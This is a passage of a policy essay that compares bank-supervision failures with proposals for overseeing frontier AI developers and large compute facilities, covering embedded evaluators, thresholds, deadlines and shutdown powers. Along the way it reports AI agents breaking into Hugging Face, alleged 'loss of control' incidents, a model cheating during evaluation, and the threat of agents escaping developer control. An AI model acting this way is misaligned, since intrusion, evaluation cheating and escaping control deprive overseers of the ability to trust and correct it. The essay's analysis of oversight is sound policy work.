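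Clear authority makes decisions faster but not necessarily stricter. At OTS, Darrel Dochow used his authority over his region to approve Washington Mutual's weak board resolution and IndyMac's backdated capital, decisions a committee might have stopped. The new structure's success will therefore depend largely on whether examiners can record a disagreement with their regional leader and take it to someone else.

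In the same speech, Bowman said the Federal Reserve would consider raising the asset thresholds for stricter rules and adjusting them every five years for inflation and economic growth. This would keep banks from facing tougher supervision merely because prices had risen. Higher thresholds could also delay closer supervision of a bank that is growing much faster than the economy, as the higher threshold for large-bank supervision did at SVB after 2018.

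## What the cases imply for a supervisor of large AI computing facilities

Developers train advanced AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. A compute supervisor would be a public body that licenses the largest of these centres and oversees them continuously, as examiners oversee a big bank. As of December 2026, no government is known to have created one.

Governments regulate data centres for other purposes. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* reports that the US Senate has passed a bill that would make facilities drawing more than 20 megawatts pay more towards the electricity grid. Export controls are more relevant to AI safety because they limit who may use advanced chips. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, the 2025 deals to sell American chips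 to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia included security and reporting requirements for some users. But these requirements are attached to the chip sales rather than to a licence to run a facility.

The main safety bills in Congress concern developers and their models. One of them would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

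### Proposals that borrow from financial supervision

Researchers have discussed supervising the most capable ("frontier") AI models for several years. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) listed a supervisory authority and licences among the options, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

Peter Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as a combination of powers to gather information and discretion to act on it. He would use it only where no other kind of regulation could achieve the goal, where the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could achieve the goal. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The bank failures bear mainly on the third, since examiners usually had the information but often did not use their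 discretion.

In his shorter account, *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law that would bar developers from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practices. If they found serious risks, they could delay a model's release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

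Wills acknowledges that supervisors may defer to companies that can pay much higher salaries, and may also use their powers too vigorously. He does not list delay as a separate danger, but at SVB, officials delayed even after they had come to doubt the managers.

Wills proposes supervising developers, while a compute supervisor would oversee the companies that run the data centres. One developer may rent chips from several operators, and one operator may serve many developers. A compute supervisor could count chips, check who was renting them and have a customer cut off, but it would learn little about how a model behaves. ControlAI, a campaign group, comes closest to proposing this kind of supervision. Its proposed licence would require holders to track their hardware and verify who their customers are.

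*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) draws on a different financial regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a government agency. Thomas proposes a similar body to oversee every company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. Google has published its own version of the idea, and Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop another.

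Thomas's proposal includes the kind of deadline that was missing at SVB. The government agency could tell the private body to propose a rule by a set date, and could write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. He contrasts this with the electricity industry, where the federal regulator can order a new reliability standard but cannot impose consequences for a poor one.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes relying on private certifiers authorised by the government. Developers who opted in would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. If developers could choose among certifiers, they would have the same kind of leverage as a savings bank that could change its supervisor by changing its charter.

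### Existing arrangements and their power to compel a remedy

| Arrangement | Who is covered | Can it compel a remedy? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's powers since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU | Yes, with fines for refusal |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by agreement | No; at most they can publish |
| Illinois's audit law | Large AI developers | An audit duty does not by itself require repairs |
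| Planned US review before release | Developers that take part | No, if it is truly voluntary |

The European Commission has the strongest of these powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its authority covers models, but it does not license the data centres where developers train them.

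In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to publish reasoned conclusions about evidence it cannot make public.

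Anthropic compared METR's employee-level access to that of resident examiners at large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The access is similar, but METR's powers are almost the opposite of the examiners'. Bank examiners keep their findings secret and can seek a legal order against a bank. METR can publish its findings, subject to narrow redactions that it may publicly dispute, but it cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Publicity may be easier to use with AI companies than with banks, because a critical report on an AI company would not start a bank run.

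OpenAI's terms are weaker. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. In many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessment team and choose which staff they meet, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce agreed to a pilot of only six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access.

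*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it also lets the company delay bad news unless the assessor is allowed to publish after a fixed date.

The American government has already forced a company to disable an AI model, even though it had no supervisory regime. Thomas reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, then lifted the restriction after informal negotiations. An emergency power like this can compel a remedy, but it does not provide examiners who know what remedy to require.

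### Findings that miss the main hazard

Issues such as staff passwords and fire doors could distract examiners at an AI data centre as much as technology problems did at SVB. A compute supervisor could publish a short list of main hazards, such as a hidden customer training a powerful model, thieves copying a model, or AI agents escaping their developer's control. Each year, examiners would record which hazard worried them most at each facility and which open finding, once resolved, would reduce it. If no open finding would reduce that hazard, they would have to write one that would or explain why they had not.

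The drawback is that examiners may stop looking for hazards not on the list. First Republic's short list of findings omitted the bank's main risk. A compute supervisor would therefore need to reserve some examiner time for open-ended inquiry.

Supervision takes people, and AI companies produce far more material than a small team can read. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating and, Mother Jones reports, had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs predicts that the six METR employees at Anthropic will spend most of their capacity just keeping up.

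Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, a team of 15, about the size of the one that examined Washington Mutual in 2007, would cost $15 million a year for each operator.

### Triggers that lag the danger

In AI, the closest equivalent to a late capital trigger is a test shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The voluntary framework described in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) would also evaluate models before public release, so it could miss harm that occurs while a company is still using a model internally.

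Two bills described by Crowell & Moring would create powers that apply even later. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. Like the power to close a bank, these powers would be useful as a last resort, but they would not make anyone act early.

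A data centre gives earlier signals. The supervisor could monitor how many chips an operator installs, how much electricity it uses, what share of its chips goes to customers with unknown owners, and when a very large training run begins. Crossing a limit would trigger a special examination or a pause in accepting new customers. Most of these alarms would be false, because most large training runs and customers with unknown owners are harmless. The signals also measure scale rather than danger, a weakness Thomas concedes in his own threshold.

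### Dependence on a few companies for fees and information

If five operators of equal size funded a compute supervisor, each would provide 20 percent of the supervisor's income, a larger share than OTS received from Washington Mutual. Thomas would fund his proposed body by charging the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. That would reduce any single AI developer's influence, but a compute supervisor funded this way would still depend on the companies it supervised.

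Congress could instead set the charge by law, collect it in a public fund and fix the supervisor's budget for several years at a time. The supervisor's income would then depend on Congress rather than on keeping a particular operator happy, though Congress could still cut the budget when AI companies complained.

Reducing a supervisor's dependence on companies for information is harder. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the access, and its communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. A compute supervisor could check some facts by comparing an operator's reports with chip makers' sales records and the electricity company's meter readings, but it would still rely on the operator to learn what each customer was doing. If it collected that information itself, customers would lose some privacy and the supervisor would become a target for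 hackers, as Wills warns.

### Authority that is unclear or needs another agency's consent

Several American authorities already have a role in AI oversight. The Commerce Department has used export controls, and California has sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that it alleges showed a "loss of control", as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The two emergency powers before Congress would go to different departments. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that states may move faster than Congress, which would add more agencies. A new compute supervisor could easily end up waiting for other agencies, as the FDIC did at Washington Mutual.

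The law could prevent this by naming one lead agency with the power to act alone. The agency would consult the others, but its deadlines would stay the same if they did not reply. A second agency would receive the same information and could act if the lead agency had not decided in time.

Under this arrangement, two agencies with power over the same operator may give it conflicting instructions, and an official who can act alone can make a bad decision quickly, as Darrel Dochow did when he approved IndyMac's backdated capital. Thomas notes that the American president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. A strong lead agency would therefore be an obvious target for political pressure from an operator.

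### Operators that outgrow their tier

A compute supervisor should be able to anticipate growth more easily than the Federal Reserve did at SVB, because an operator has to order chips and arrange electricity long before it can use them. The supervisor could set the level of supervision by planned capacity and assign examiners before a new building opened. Some of this work would be wasted, since operators delay or cancel many projects, and a finished facility might have to wait if the examiners were not ready.

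The supervisor would also have to count all of an operator's sites together, or the operator could stay below the limit by building several smaller ones. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) similarly proposes that rules for AI developers cover large companies rather than particular models. Thomas would let the government designate individual companies that had clearly structured themselves to avoid the rules.

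A computing facility's size may also become a less reliable guide to the danger it poses. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that Britain's AI Safety Institute might not have enough expertise to evaluate frontier models if progress spread beyond a handful of companies. A supervisor of computing facilities could face the same problem if small facilities became able to train dangerous models.

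### A hypothetical operator with weak customer checks

In a hypothetical case, an operator rents out 100,000 chips. Examiners check 20 of its large customers and find six whose real owners the operator does not know. The six rent 12,000 chips between them. Nobody realises that a single group controls all six and is using the chips to train one model.

Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. Over a month of about 2.6 million seconds, it performs roughly 1.05 × 10²¹ operations. The time the group needs to reach Thomas's threshold is therefore:

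10²⁶ ÷ (12,000 × 1.05 × 10²¹) ≈ 7.9 months

The table compares two ways of supervising the operator. The last column gives the group's progress towards the threshold if nobody stops it.

| Month | Open-ended follow-up | Fixed deadlines with automatic referral | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Examiners tell the operator to improve its checks within a reasonable time | Examiners require it to identify every large customer by month 3 and to accept no new ones without checks | 0% |
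| 1 | The operator promises a plan | The operator reports that six customers remain unidentified | 13% |
| 3 | A new head of compliance asks for more time | Examiners find the six still unidentified, and the case goes automatically to an enforcement official | 38% |
| 4 | Examiners accept a later date | The official suspends the six customers, and their training run stops | 50% |
| 6 | The operator buys new software, and examiners note progress | The operator passes a new test, and the official lifts the order on its checks | 76% |
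| 8 | Examiners test again and find five customers unidentified | No action needed | 101% |
| 10 | Officials discuss an order, and their lawyers ask for more evidence | Examiners confirm that the repair has lasted | 126% |
| 13 | A second agency is still reviewing the draft order | No action needed | 164% |

Every step in the open-ended version is defensible by itself, and most have a precedent at Washington Mutual or SVB.

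Under fixed deadlines, examiners state a testable result in their first finding, and the operator cannot extend the deadline by presenting a plan. An enforcement official outside the examination team must either issue an order within a month or sign written reasons for refusing. Examiners can still misjudge a problem, but they cannot leave it unresolved indefinitely.

The supervisor should base each deadline on how quickly the danger could grow, even if the operator usually needs longer for such a repair. If the chips were two and a half times as fast, the group would reach the threshold in little more than three months, before the official acted. In this case, the supervisor could also have suspended the six customers at once. Thomas proposes 10²⁶ operations only as a threshold for oversight, so passing it would not in itself be a disaster.

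The group could also take its work to another operator. Computing power can shift in a similar way within a single company. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities. The computing power it allocated to them fell by about 59 percent the following week, while the amount for its other models rose by about 17 percent, offsetting most of the decline, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A compute supervisor would need to tell other operators about suspended customers, or its orders would mostly shift the work to those operators.

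### The risk of needless shutdowns

Critics can object that automatic triggers would stop a great deal of harmless work. Most customers with hidden owners would probably be protecting a business secret, not training dangerous models. If the 12,000 suspended chips rented for $2 an hour each, a two-month suspension would lose about $35 million in rent. If it had a 1 percent chance of preventing harm, it would be worthwhile only if that harm exceeded $3.5 billion. Nobody can yet estimate either the chance or the harm with much confidence.

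Closing the whole facility would do far more harm, because it would interrupt service to many customers who had done nothing wrong. Referral to an official should therefore be automatic, but shutdown should not, and any order should cover only the customers who failed the check. The operator should be able to appeal within days.

These safeguards could weaken the trigger. An official who feared blame for a false alarm could sign a refusal every time, and the deadline would become a formality. An outside inspector could review the refusals each year, but would be just as uncertain about which customers were dangerous.

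Abrupt shutdowns can also happen when everything is left to officials' discretion. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 without a published trigger. Operators might rather have a known deadline and a right of appeal than an order they could not foresee.

### Where the comparison with banks weakens

Banks and their supervisors at least agree on how to calculate capital, but AI has no comparable measure of how dangerous a system is. METR reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating by the model, so two competent evaluators could reach quite different results. A compute supervisor could accurately count chips and unidentified customers, but an operator could reasonably argue in court that neither number proves its facility is unsafe.

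AI computing facilities also have no equivalent of the FDIC, which has its own money at stake when a bank fails. That stake did not make the FDIC act early at Signature, but a deposit insurer provides a second group of examiners, and a large loss to its fund triggers a material loss review. Much of the evidence about IndyMac, SVB, Signature and First Republic comes from those reviews. Since no insurance loss would trigger an inquiry into a computing facility, a law on these facilities would have to specify which incidents require one and who conducts it.

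Bank supervisors know how to close a bank, but no agency has an established way to take over an AI data centre, secure the models stored there and maintain service for its harmless customers. If closure would cause chaos, supervisors will hesitate to order it, and operators will know that. A supervisor could require each operator to plan how to cut off a single customer and transfer the others to another facility. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems, which is only the first part of such a plan.

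Harm from AI may also come faster than the two-day run on SVB. AI agents might do serious damage within hours, and nobody can recall a stolen model once copies have spread. Monthly deadlines suit slow problems such as poor customer checks, but for fast ones the operator needs authority to disconnect a customer without asking the supervisor first. Examiners could test how quickly the operator can do this by telling it, without warning, to disconnect a dummy account.
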